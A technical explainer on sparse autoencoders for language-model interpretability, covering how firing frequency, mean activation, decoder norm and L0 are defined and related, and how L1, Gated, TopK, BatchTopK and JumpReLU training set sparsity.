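# Sparsity, mean activation and decoder norm as diagnostics of sparse autoencoder features in language models

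## What is a sparse autoencoder, and which numbers are reported for each feature?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts that people can read. A language model turns each token of text (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers, which each layer updates and passes to the next. The autoencoder rewrites such a list as a weighted sum of a small number of vectors, often a few dozen, chosen from thousands. Each vector belongs to a learned unit called a feature, and many features have a recognisable subject, such as a topic or a programming construct. People who publish an autoencoder usually also report how often each feature fires (its sparsity), how strongly it fires (its mean activation) and how long its vector is (its decoder norm). These numbers take little computation,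 and researchers use them to sort features, discard some and judge whether a training run went well.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Neurons, the individual entries in the model's list of numbers, are hard to interpret, even though they are the obvious units to inspect. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a unit that responds to only one concept monosemantic.

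The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, meaning its own weighted combination of neurons. For example, two neurons could represent three concepts as arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart, where the two coordinates are the values of the two neurons. If one concept is present at strength 1, the state of the network is that concept's arrow. Measuring the state along each arrow gives 1 for the concept that is present and −0.5 for each of the others, so discarding negative readings recovers the right answer. Individual neurons, however, still respond to several concepts. If the first arrow lies along the first neuron's axis, that neuron takes the values 1, −0.5 and −0.5 for the three concepts.

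Superposition depends on concepts being sparse, meaning that most of them are absent on any one token. When two of the three concepts are present, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which identifies the right pair but at half strength. When all three are present, the arrows cancel and every reading is zero.

Bricken and colleagues tried training language models whose neurons each respond to only one thing, up to the extreme of letting only one neuron fire at a time, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. They explain this with a toy case in which a model has a single on-off neuron and the text contains four mutually exclusive, equally likely situations, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token correctly and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B,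 the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favors the polysemantic neuron, because it gives the lower loss. The alternative is to leave the language model as it is and decompose its activations after training.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Let $x$ be the language model's activation vector on one token: the list of $n$ numbers at one chosen place in the network. The autoencoder has $m$ features, with $m$ usually much larger than $n$. In the compact notation of *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), lightly adapted, it computes

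$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The left-hand equation is the encoder. The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row per feature, $b_{\text{enc}}$ holds one offset per feature, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets many entries to zero. The classic choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result, $f(x)$, is a list of $m$ non-negative numbers. Its $i$-th entry, $f_i(x)$, is the activation of feature $i$ on that token, and the feature fires when this number is above zero.

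The right-hand equation is the decoder, and it is easier to read with the matrix product written out:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\,d_i.$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, the autoencoder's approximation of $x$. The $i$-th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, written $d_i$, is the decoder vector of feature $i$, and it contributes to the reconstruction only when the feature fires. Together, the decoder vectors form the dictionary. The decoder also adds a constant vector, $b_{\text{dec}}$, on every token.

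The encoder measures the activation vector along many directions and sets low readings to zero, as in the arrow example but on a larger scale. Bricken and colleagues subtract the decoder's constant vector from $x$ before encoding, and newer designs replace ReLU with a learned threshold or a rule that keeps only the largest activations. The number of features also varies widely. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, each on 8 billion activation vectors, and did most of their detailed analysis on one with 4,096 features.

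With more decoder vectors than neurons, a given $x$ generally has infinitely many exact decompositions, and nearly all of them would involve thousands of features at once. Training needs a reason to prefer the short ones. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey of 138 studies, give the common form of the training loss as

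$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(f(x))\,\right].$$

$\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over the activation vectors in the training data, and $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2$ is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and its approximation. $\Omega$ is the sparsity penalty, which grows when more features fire or when they fire more strongly. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the reconstruction error. Bricken and colleagues used the L1 penalty, the sum of all the feature activations on a token. Other designs penalize the number of features that fire, or drop the penalty and directly limit how many features can fire.

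The loss has no term for whether a feature matches anything the language model represents. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat recovering the true underlying structure as separate from reconstruction and sparsity. No summary number computed from a trained autoencoder should be taken as proof of that recovery either.

### The summary numbers

All but one of the numbers come from running the autoencoder over a sample of $T$ tokens and keeping a record of the activations. Write $x_t$ for the activation vector on token $t$, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ for a count that is 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 when it does not. For feature $i$:

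$$\text{firing frequency:}\quad p_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[f_i(x_t) > 0]$$

$$\text{mean activation when active:}\quad \mu_i = \frac{\sum_t f_i(x_t)}{\sum_t \mathbf{1}[f_i(x_t) > 0]}$$

$$\text{overall mean activation:}\quad \bar{f}_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_i(x_t) = p_i\,\mu_i$$

$$\text{maximum activation:}\quad M_i = \max_t f_i(x_t)$$

Unlike the other numbers, the decoder norm can be computed without any text, because it depends only on the trained weights. It is the length of the decoder vector, $\lVert d_i\rVert_2$, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Multiplying it by an activation gives the contribution size, $f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert_2$, the length of the vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction on that token.

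L0 belongs to the autoencoder as a whole. It is the average number of features that fire per token:

$$L_0 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[f_i(x_t) > 0].$$

The table below describes an invented autoencoder with four features, A to D, for a model with two neurons. The upper rows show each feature's activations on ten tokens, and the lower rows show the numbers calculated from them.

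| Token | A | B | C | D | Features firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| **Number of firings** | 8 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 14 |
| **Firing frequency** | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.4 (sum) |
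| **Mean activation when active** | 1.25 | 4 | 10 | 2.5 | |
| **Overall mean activation** | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.7 (sum) |
| **Maximum activation** | 2 | 5 | 10 | 3 | |
| **Decoder vector** | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.3, −0.4) | (−2.4, 3.2) | |
| **Decoder norm** | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | |
| **Mean contribution size when active** | 1.25 | 4 | 5 | 10 | |

Feature B fires on tokens 2, 5 and 8, so its firing frequency is 3/10. Its activations on those tokens add up to 12, so its mean activation is 12/3 = 4 when active and 12/10 = 1.2 over all 10 tokens. The last column shows 14 firings over the 10 tokens, so L0 is 14/10 = 1.4.

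Features A and C have the same overall mean activation, 1.0, even though A activates weakly on nearly every token and C activates strongly on only one. The overall mean alone therefore can't distinguish them.

Mean activation alone is also misleading when comparing C and D. When active, C has four times the mean activation of D, but D's decoder vector is eight times as long, so D adds a vector twice as long to the reconstruction. Activations have no fixed scale, because halving a feature's decoder vector and doubling its activations leaves the reconstruction unchanged. For this reason, Lamsiyah and colleagues ask researchers to record how they normalised the decoder. Bricken and colleagues gave every decoder vector length 1, so a feature's activation equals the length of the vector it adds.

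### Where published definitions differ

Two papers that both report a "density" or a "mean activation" may have measured different things, because papers differ on when a feature counts as firing. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests autoencoders on synthetic data with known concepts, uses the common definition given above, an activation greater than zero. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) counts a feature as active on an example only if its activation exceeds the median of all positive activations, pooled over every feature and example. Because this threshold is a median, it removes about half of all firings. Features with generally weak activations lose most of their firings, while those with strong activations keep nearly all of theirs.

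Density also depends on the unit being counted. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of a chat model's personas, defines density as the percentage of samples in which a feature is active, with each conversation counted as one sample. The words "you" and "I" can appear several times in a conversation, but a single firing makes the feature count as active. If every conversation contained "I" ten times and a feature fired on one of the ten, its density would be 100%, although it fired on only 10% of those words. The paper's mean activation is an average over all samples, including those where the feature is inactive, so it corresponds to the overall mean and is lower when a feature fires rarely.

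Maximum activation is the most fragile of these numbers because it depends on a single token, and it varies widely between features. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) recorded maxima over 17.5 million tokens and concluded that no fixed cut-off would work for all features, because some never reach a value that others nearly always exceed. The paper therefore divides each activation by the feature's own maximum before applying a threshold. This division can fail if the sample includes the start-of-sequence marker. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) found that some features take values at the start of a sequence that are orders of magnitude above their values on normal text. The maximum of such a feature then comes from the marker, and dividing by it shrinks every ordinary activation to almost nothing.

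### Two meanings of "sparsity"

The word "sparsity" causes confusion in this literature because it can refer to two quantities. Sparsity per token is the number of features that fire on a token, counted across a row of the worked table. Its average over tokens is called L0. Sparsity per feature is how often a feature fires across tokens, counted down a column, and is called the firing frequency. An autoencoder has one L0 but a separate firing frequency for each feature.

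Public dashboards show both firing frequency and L0, but under labels that a newcomer could easily misread. The website Neuronpedia has a page for each feature of many published autoencoders. According to its guide, *SAE Features*, each page shows basic statistics, the texts on which the feature is most active, and the output tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. Feature 6859, for example, belongs to an autoencoder with 16,384 features from Gemma Scope, a collection that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 models. An automatic labeller described the feature as terms related to "density", and the tokens it most promotes are spellings of that word. The firing frequency appears at the bottom of the page as "Activations Density 0.216%". The L0 appears only in the autoencoder's file path, which ends in "average_l0_82". The dashboard draws on 36,864 prompts of 128 tokens each, or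 about 4.7 million tokens. A frequency of 0.216% therefore means roughly 10,200 firings.

SAELens, an open-source library for training and loading sparse autoencoders, uses "sparsity" for both per-token and per-feature measures. Its current guide, *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, lists "the sparsity of the SAE" among the metrics it logs during training. The settings that the guide groups under sparsity control also act per token. `l1_coefficient` and `l0_coefficient` set the weight of a penalty, and `k` sets the number of active features directly. An older version of the guide also describes `feature_sampling_window`, which governs how SAELens reports its per-feature "feature sparsity stats". Before version 6, the standard loading function also returned a "feature sparsity tensor" with each autoencoder. Version 6 moved it to a separate function.

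The per-feature "sparsity" label is also backwards, because a higher value means a less sparse feature. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, an early public release, plots "log10 feature sparsity" for each feature and explains in brackets that this means how often the feature fires. A feature that fires on one token in a thousand has the value −3, and one that fires on one token in ten has −1.

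### L0 is the sum of the firing frequencies

The two kinds of sparsity are tied together by counting. Every firing is one non-zero cell in a grid of tokens and features, and the total is the same whether one counts by row or by column. In symbols, swap the order of the two sums in the definition of L0:

$$L_0 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[f_i(x_t) > 0] = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[f_i(x_t) > 0]\right) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i.$$

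In the worked table, 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.4. The identity holds for any features, including correlated, redundant or meaningless ones. Both sides must use the same tokens and the same threshold, but published figures often don't. For instance, *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* takes the densities of Gemma Scope features from Neuronpedia and computes those of its own autoencoders on 100 million tokens from a different corpus.

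Dividing $L_0$ by the number of features, $m$, gives the average firing frequency without examining individual features. In an autoencoder with 16,384 features and an L0 of 80, a feature fires on 80/16,384 = 0.49% of tokens on average. For the Gemma Scope autoencoder with an L0 of 82, the average is 0.50%, so the "density" feature, at 0.216%, fires less than half as often as the average.

That does not make it unusual, because a few very frequent features can raise the average above the frequency of most features. If 40 of the 16,384 features each fire on 30% of tokens, they supply 40 × 0.3 = 12 of the 80 firings per token, or 15%, though they make up only 0.24% of the dictionary. The remaining 16,344 features supply the other 68 firings, so their average frequency is 0.42%, compared with 0.49% for the whole dictionary. The autoencoders in the GPT-2 release have about 25,000 features each,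 and L0 runs from 12 in the first layer to 71 in layer 9. The average frequency in layer 9 is therefore about 0.29%, or −2.5 on the logarithmic scale. The same post describes a healthy distribution as one with most of its mass below −3, or 0.1%. If layer 9 has that shape, a minority of frequent features must be raising the average above the frequency of most features.

Two autoencoders with the same L0 can therefore differ a good deal in how often their features fire. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) held L0 at 32 and compared samples of features from three training methods. The median firing frequency was 0.24% for the paper's own method, which uses gradients from the language model, 0.43% for a method that keeps only the top activations on each token, and 1.10% for one that trains end to end on the language model's output. The gradient method, despite having the lowest median, also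 had more features that fire on over 10% of tokens. For dictionaries of the same width, we would expect this from the identity, because a few very frequent features leave less of the fixed total for the rest.

The count also limits what training can produce. If at most $k$ features can fire per token, then $T$ tokens contain at most $Tk$ firings, however many features the dictionary has. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* notes that this cap partly explains why its plots show a growing tail of rarely active features as the dictionary widens, so the tail is not purely a discovery about the data. *SynthSAEBench* instead sets how often each of some 16,000 synthetic concepts occurs, which results in an L0 of 34. With a real language model, nobody knows how often the concepts occur, so nobody can work out the right L0 in advance.

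Swapping the order of the sums in the same way, but with activations instead of firings, shows that the average total activation per token equals the sum of the features' overall mean activations, which is 3.7 in the worked table. When every decoder vector has length 1, an L1 penalty is proportional to this total.

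## How does the training penalty set the level of sparsity?

An L1 penalty increases with the size of feature activations, whereas the aim of sparsity is for few features to fire. L1 does make features fire less often, but it also lowers their activations when they do fire, and a single feature can show both effects.

### One feature under two penalties

Suppose the activation vector on some token is $x = s\,d$, where $d$ is a decoder vector of length 1 and $s$ is the strength of one concept. The autoencoder outputs $a\,d$, so the reconstruction error is $(s-a)^2$. With an L1 penalty, the loss is

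$$(s-a)^2 + \lambda a, \qquad a \ge 0.$$

Its derivative, $-2(s-a)+\lambda$, is zero at $a = s - \lambda/2$. If $s$ is below $\lambda/2$, that value is negative, which is not allowed, and the lowest loss is at $a = 0$. The solution is therefore

$$a = \max(0,\; s - \lambda/2).$$

The feature fires only when the concept's strength $s$ is above $\lambda/2$, the firing threshold. Above this threshold, the activation falls short of $s$ by $\lambda/2$, an error called shrinkage. At $s = 2$ and $\lambda = 1$, the best activation is 1.5, with a loss of 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75, while the accurate activation of 2 has a loss of 2. The shortfall is the same at every strength, so it is a larger share of $s$ for weaker concepts: 5% at $s = 10$, 25% at $s = 2$ and 83% at $s = 0.6$.

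Now replace the L1 penalty with a fixed cost $\lambda$ for firing at all, often called an L0 penalty:

$$(s-a)^2 + \lambda\,\mathbf{1}[a>0].$$

A firing penalty adds $\lambda$ to the loss whenever the feature fires, whatever its activation, so the best activation is $a = s$, with no shrinkage. If the feature stays silent, the loss is $s^2$. It should therefore fire when $s^2 > \lambda$, which puts the threshold at $\sqrt{\lambda}$. For example, at $s = 2$ and $\lambda = 1$, the feature fires with an activation of exactly 2.

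This is closer to what people want from a sparse autoencoder, but two obstacles make it hard to use. First, training adjusts weights by following the slope of the loss, and the number of firing features has no slope, because a slightly larger activation still counts as one firing feature. Second, a ReLU's output rises continuously from zero, so a feature that has only just started to fire has an activation near zero, whereas the solution above jumps from 0 to $\sqrt{\lambda}$.

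The ReLU would cause errors in feature activations even without the penalty. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) illustrates this with a feature whose encoder reading is high when the concept is present and low, but not always negative, when it is absent. A plain ReLU lets the low positive readings through as false firings. Lowering the encoder's offset enough to remove them reduces the true firings by the same amount.

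### From a threshold to a firing frequency

A concept occurs at many strengths, so a feature's threshold determines how often the feature fires. If a concept is present on 2% of tokens and its strength is exponentially distributed with mean 1, the share of occurrences stronger than $t$ is $e^{-t}$. A feature with threshold $t$ then fires on $2\% \times e^{-t}$ of tokens. An L1 penalty produces this threshold when $\lambda = 2t$, and a firing penalty produces it when $\lambda = t^2$.

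| Threshold $t$ | Firing frequency | Mean activation when active, L1 | Mean activation when active, firing penalty | Squared error, L1 | Squared error, firing penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.81% | 1 | 1.1 | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| 0.5 | 1.21% | 1 | 1.5 | 9.0% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 0.74% | 1 | 2 | 26% | 8.0% |

The last two columns give the reconstruction error as a share of the concept's total squared strength. At the same firing frequency, L1 has the larger error in every row, because it misses the weak occurrences and also understates the strong ones.

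If a feature's true activations follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the mean activation when active stays at 1 under L1, even though every remaining activation is too low by $t$. Raising the threshold $t$ removes the weakest activations, which raises the mean, and subtracts more from the rest, which lowers it by the same amount. A firing penalty removes the weakest activations without subtracting from the rest, so the mean is $1 + t$.

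Other distributions of strength give different means. If the concept always had strength 1, the L1 mean would be $1 - t$, and the feature would never fire at $t = 1$. If strengths were spread evenly between 0 and 2, the mean would be $1 - t/2$. One therefore can't infer the amount of shrinkage from a change in mean activation between two training runs without already knowing the concept's true strengths. All three firing frequencies in the table are below the concept's true frequency of 2%.

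### Why the same coefficient gives different L0 values

Both thresholds, $\lambda/2$ and $\sqrt{\lambda}$, are in the units of the activation vectors. If every vector becomes 10 times as long, every $s$ becomes 10 times as large, but the thresholds don't change. In the example with a firing penalty of $\lambda = 1$, the threshold of 1 then corresponds to 0.1 on the old scale, and the firing frequency rises from 0.74% to 1.81%. Multiplying $\lambda$ by 10 for L1, or by 100 for a firing penalty, offsets the change.

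The layers of real language models differ by at least this much. In *Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind's collection of autoencoders for its Gemma 3 models, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) report that the lengths of activation vectors can vary by several orders of magnitude between layers and sites. Before training, they scale all the vectors from one site by a single number, so that the mean squared length is 1. After training, they fold that number into the autoencoder's weights so that users can feed in unscaled vectors. If the decoder vectors keep length 1, this step also returns the feature activations to the model's own scale, so mean activations from different layers aren't directly comparable.

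Other groups scale the vectors differently. *Circuits Updates* (Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a set of research notes from Anthropic, gives them a mean length of $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of entries. With 512 entries per vector, the typical length is 22.6 instead of about 1, and a firing penalty needs a coefficient roughly 512 times as large to have the same effect. A published $\lambda$ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the vectors were scaled.

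A third option is to scale every vector separately. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao et al., 2025) subtracts the mean of each vector's entries and then divides the vector by its length. This removes differences in length between tokens and between layers, so an activation measures a concept's share of the vector rather than its absolute strength.

Even with scaling, the coefficient needed for a given L0 varies across models and layers, because they also differ in how many concepts they represent and how the strengths of those concepts are distributed. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, tuned firing penalties to reach L0 values of 16, 32 and 64 on two models. The coefficients were 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 for GPT-2 Small, and 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 for Gemma 2 2B. Lowering L0 from 64 to 16 therefore required a fivefold increase in the coefficient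 on GPT-2 Small and a twentyfold increase on Gemma 2 2B. Input scale alone can't fully explain the difference between the models, because it would have multiplied all three coefficients by the same factor.

### Measuring shrinkage, and the first remedies

A reconstruction can be shorter than the original vector even without a penalty, so comparing their lengths does not isolate the shrinkage that the penalty causes. If the reconstruction points in a slightly wrong direction, making it somewhat shorter than the original reduces the squared error. At an angle of 30 degrees, the length that minimizes the error is 87% of the original.

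Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, use a measure called $\gamma$ that avoids this problem. It is the number by which one should divide all the reconstructions to make the squared error as small as possible:

$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[\,x\cdot\hat{x}\,]}.$$

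An unbiased autoencoder has $\gamma = 1$, and shrinkage lowers it. For the single token with $s = 2$ and $\lambda = 1$, $\gamma$ is 1.5/2 = 0.75. For the population example under L1, $\gamma$ is $2/(2+t)$, which gives 0.95, 0.80 and 0.67 for the three thresholds. Shrinkage that leaves the mean activation unchanged is therefore easy to see in $\gamma$. However, computing $\gamma$ requires the original vectors, and a feature's published summary numbers are not enough.

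Autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty on a one-layer language model and on Pythia-2.8B had $\gamma$ below 1, and $\gamma$ fell further as $\lambda$ rose, as the derivation predicts.

One early remedy was to scale the trained features' activations back up without changing the features themselves. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that this does not remove all the damage, because L1 training may also produce worse encoder and decoder directions, which rescaling does not correct.

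Their remedy, the Gated autoencoder, separates whether a feature fires from how strongly it fires. The encoder computes a gate reading and a magnitude reading for each feature. If the gate reading is positive, the feature fires, and its activation is the magnitude reading passed through a ReLU. The L1 penalty applies only to positive gate readings, so it no longer shrinks the activations that the decoder uses.

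However, the gate's on-off step has no slope, so the main reconstruction error can't train the gate. The penalty alone would push all the gate readings to zero. The loss therefore includes the error of a second reconstruction, which a frozen copy of the decoder makes from the positive gate readings. This term rewards gates for opening when they are useful, but it adds 50% to the computation of each training step. To limit the number of extra weights, both readings use the same encoder direction, with separate offsets and a learned scale factor between them.

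Gated autoencoders had $\gamma$ close to 1 in these tests and needed about half as many firing features for similar reconstruction quality. SAELens now classifies both gated and L1 autoencoders as legacy designs.

### Setting L0 directly: TopK and BatchTopK

Gated training still requires a search for the $\lambda$ that gives the desired L0. TopK, which Gao and colleagues at OpenAI adopted from a 2013 design by Makhzani and Frey, drops the penalty. The encoder computes a value for every feature, keeps the $k$ largest on each token and sets the rest to zero. L0 therefore equals $k$ as long as the $k$ largest values are positive, which Gao and colleagues found was almost always true. The loss is the reconstruction error plus an auxiliary term for dead features, described below. Neither term pushes the surviving activations down, so TopK also avoids the shrinkage that the penalty causes.

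Without a penalty, TopK keeps the $k$ largest readings on each token, so whether a feature fires depends on the readings of the other features. Suppose $k = 2$ and four features have readings of 9, 7, 6 and 1 on token 1, and 3, 2, 1 and 0.5 on token 2. TopK keeps 9 and 7 on the first token and 3 and 2 on the second. It discards the 6 but keeps the 2, because the 6 is only the third-largest reading on its token and the 2 is the second-largest.

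BatchTopK, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced, applies the limit to a whole batch. From $n$ tokens it keeps the $n \times k$ largest readings, regardless of which tokens they occur on. In the example, it keeps 9, 7 and 6 on token 1 and 3 on token 2, the four largest of the eight readings. If the decoder vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, and the readings are accurate strengths, the squared error is the sum of the squares of the discarded readings. This error is 38.25 for TopK and 6.25 for BatchTopK, with the same average L0.

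TopK and BatchTopK can both be read as penalties on firing. *Priors in Time* (2025) shows that the limit in TopK corresponds to a separate coefficient $\lambda$ for each token, while BatchTopK has one coefficient for the whole batch. In the example, with a threshold of $\sqrt{\lambda}$, TopK's choice on token 1 requires a $\lambda$ between 36 and 49, and its choice on token 2 requires one between 1 and 4. Any single $\lambda$ between 4 and 9 produces the BatchTopK choice.

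A user who encodes one sentence has no training batch to compare it with. Bussmann and colleagues therefore average the smallest surviving activation from each of a number of batches, and use the result as a fixed threshold for every feature after training. Whether a feature activates on a token then no longer depends on the other tokens in the batch. L0 is no longer guaranteed to equal $k$, and it could be noticeably higher or lower on text unlike the training data.

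BatchTopK lets the number of firing features vary between tokens, and Bussmann and colleagues saw it range from one to more than 80. A cluster of very low counts came from the start-of-sequence marker, on which TopK would have used all $k$ features. At an average L0 of 32, BatchTopK reconstructed the activations of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B better than TopK did. Bussmann and colleagues did not test whether people find the features equally interpretable.

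Without countermeasures, TopK training also produces many dead features, because a feature that never reaches the top $k$ gets no gradient. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features were dead in this case. To reduce this, they initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and add an auxiliary loss that trains the dead features with the highest readings to reconstruct what the live ones missed. With both changes, only 7% of the 16 million features in their largest autoencoder were dead.

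Even with L0 fixed, the choice of method changes how the firings are distributed. In 2024, Anthropic compared the methods and counted the features above two firing frequencies:

| Training method | L0 | Features above 1% | Features above 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, $k$ = 50 | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |
| TopK, $k$ = 20 | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| L1 | 38 | 13 | 360 |

The Gated and L1 autoencoders have nearly the same L0, but the Gated one has 14 times as many features that fire on more than 0.1% of tokens. L0 is the sum of the firing frequencies, so the L1 autoencoder's 13 most frequent features can contribute at most 13 of its 38 firings per token, and the next 347 at most 3.5. At least 21.5 firings per token must therefore come from features that each fire on no more than 0.1% of tokens, which requires at least 21,500 such features. Mean activation varied most across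 features in the TopK runs and least in the L1 run.

### JumpReLU: a learned threshold for each feature

BatchTopK ends up with one threshold for all features, while JumpReLU, the method of *Jumping Ahead*, learns a separate threshold $\theta_i$ for each. If the encoder reading is above $\theta_i$, it passes through unchanged, and otherwise the activation is zero, so the activation jumps at the threshold, unlike that of a ReLU. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a firing penalty, $\lambda$ times the number of features that fire.

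The missing slope is still a problem, since moving a threshold slightly changes nothing on most tokens. The solution depends on averaging. Over many tokens, a small increase in $\theta_i$ silences the feature on the few tokens whose readings lie just above it, so the average loss does change smoothly. In slightly simplified notation, Rajamanoharan and colleagues show that its slope is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial\theta_i} = \big(B_i(\theta_i) - \lambda\big)\,p_i(\theta_i).$$

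Here $B_i(\theta_i)$ is the average increase in squared error from silencing the feature on tokens whose reading is exactly at the threshold, and $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of readings there. When $B_i(\theta_i)$ is less than $\lambda$, the penalty for one firing, the slope is negative and training raises the threshold; when it is greater, training lowers the threshold. The threshold settles where $B_i(\theta_i) = \lambda$. In the one-feature case, $B = \theta^2$, so $\theta = \sqrt{\lambda}$, as before.

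Almost no reading lies exactly at the threshold, so training uses all the readings in a narrow window around it. Too narrow a window makes the estimate noisy because few tokens contribute, while too wide a window makes it biased. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a width of 0.001 with scaled inputs. The firing penalty adjusts only the thresholds, and reconstruction error alone trains all the other weights.

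On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK at the same L0. Bussmann and colleagues report that their own method, BatchTopK, had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU on both language models they tested. On Gemma 2 2B, however, JumpReLU did less harm to the language model's predictions in all but the sparsest setting.

As before, $\lambda$ sets L0 only indirectly, which is a practical drawback. According to SAELens, the original version also needs a lot of data to work well, ideally 2 billion tokens or more.

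### Anthropic's 2025 recipe

The notes by Conerly and colleagues, from January 2025, describe a version of JumpReLU that SAELens calls easier to train. Its sparsity penalty is

$$\lambda_S \sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\, f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert_2\big), \qquad c = 4.$$

The function tanh rises steeply from 0 and then levels off at 1. A contribution of size 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.38 times $\lambda_S$, one of size 0.5 adds 0.96 times $\lambda_S$, and anything above 1 adds nearly the full $\lambda_S$. For small contributions, the penalty therefore has a slope that can train the encoder, as with L1. For large ones it is nearly constant, so it hardly shrinks them. Because the penalty depends on contribution size, the decoder vectors don't need a fixed length during training.

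Conerly and colleagues set the encoder's offsets so that each feature initially fires on a share $10{,}000/m$ of the tokens, where $m$ is the number of features. L0 therefore starts at about 10,000, far above its final value. The penalty coefficient $\lambda_S$ rises linearly from zero until the last training step. They describe final values around 10 as typical for their setup and suggest 20 as a default.

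Under the one-feature rule, a penalty of 20 means that a feature is worth using if it removes more than 20 units of squared error. When vectors with $n$ entries are scaled to length $\sqrt{n}$, their squared length is about $n$. The threshold is therefore about 4% of a vector's squared length in a model with 512 entries per vector and 0.5% in a model with 4,096, so more features can meet it in the wider model.

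Two other changes affect how easily the autoencoder trains. The window around the threshold has a width of 2. Relative to the length of a typical vector, this is about 30 times as wide as DeepMind's setting in a model whose vectors have 4,096 entries. Readings near the threshold also send gradients to all the weights, whereas in the original method they adjust only the thresholds. A further term applies a tiny penalty to features that do not fire, to pull them back towards their thresholds. Conerly and colleagues found this term extremely helpful against dead features, although they say they have not tested all their choices separately.

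Anthropic had earlier abandoned a tanh penalty because it made features harder to interpret, even though it improved L0. Anthropic reconsidered that judgment in its 2024 comparison and found it may have been too harsh, because TopK and Gated autoencoders also produced features that fired more often than L1 features but scored about as well for interpretability.

### What recent releases use

*Gemma Scope 2*, which Google DeepMind (2025) released on 19 December 2025, uses JumpReLU with a target for L0. The usual firing penalty gives way to

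$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^\star}\,\big(\lVert f(x)\rVert_0 - L_0^\star\big)^2,$$

where $\lVert f(x)\rVert_0$ is the number of features that fire on the token and $L_0^\star$ is the target. This gives JumpReLU the convenience of BatchTopK, because the user chooses L0 in advance. It also changes the incentives. Below the target, an additional firing lowers the penalty, so an autoencoder that is too sparse gets pushed to use more features. As written, the formula applies to each token separately and so also penalises variation in the count between tokens, which brings it closer to TopK than the original JumpReLU was.

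A second penalty acts on features that fire very often. With an aggressive setting, McDougall and colleagues could eliminate every feature with a firing frequency above 10%. The release also uses Matryoshka training, in which the first features in the dictionary must reconstruct the input without the later ones. According to SAELens, this tends to make the early features fire more often, so a feature's position in the dictionary partly predicts its firing frequency.

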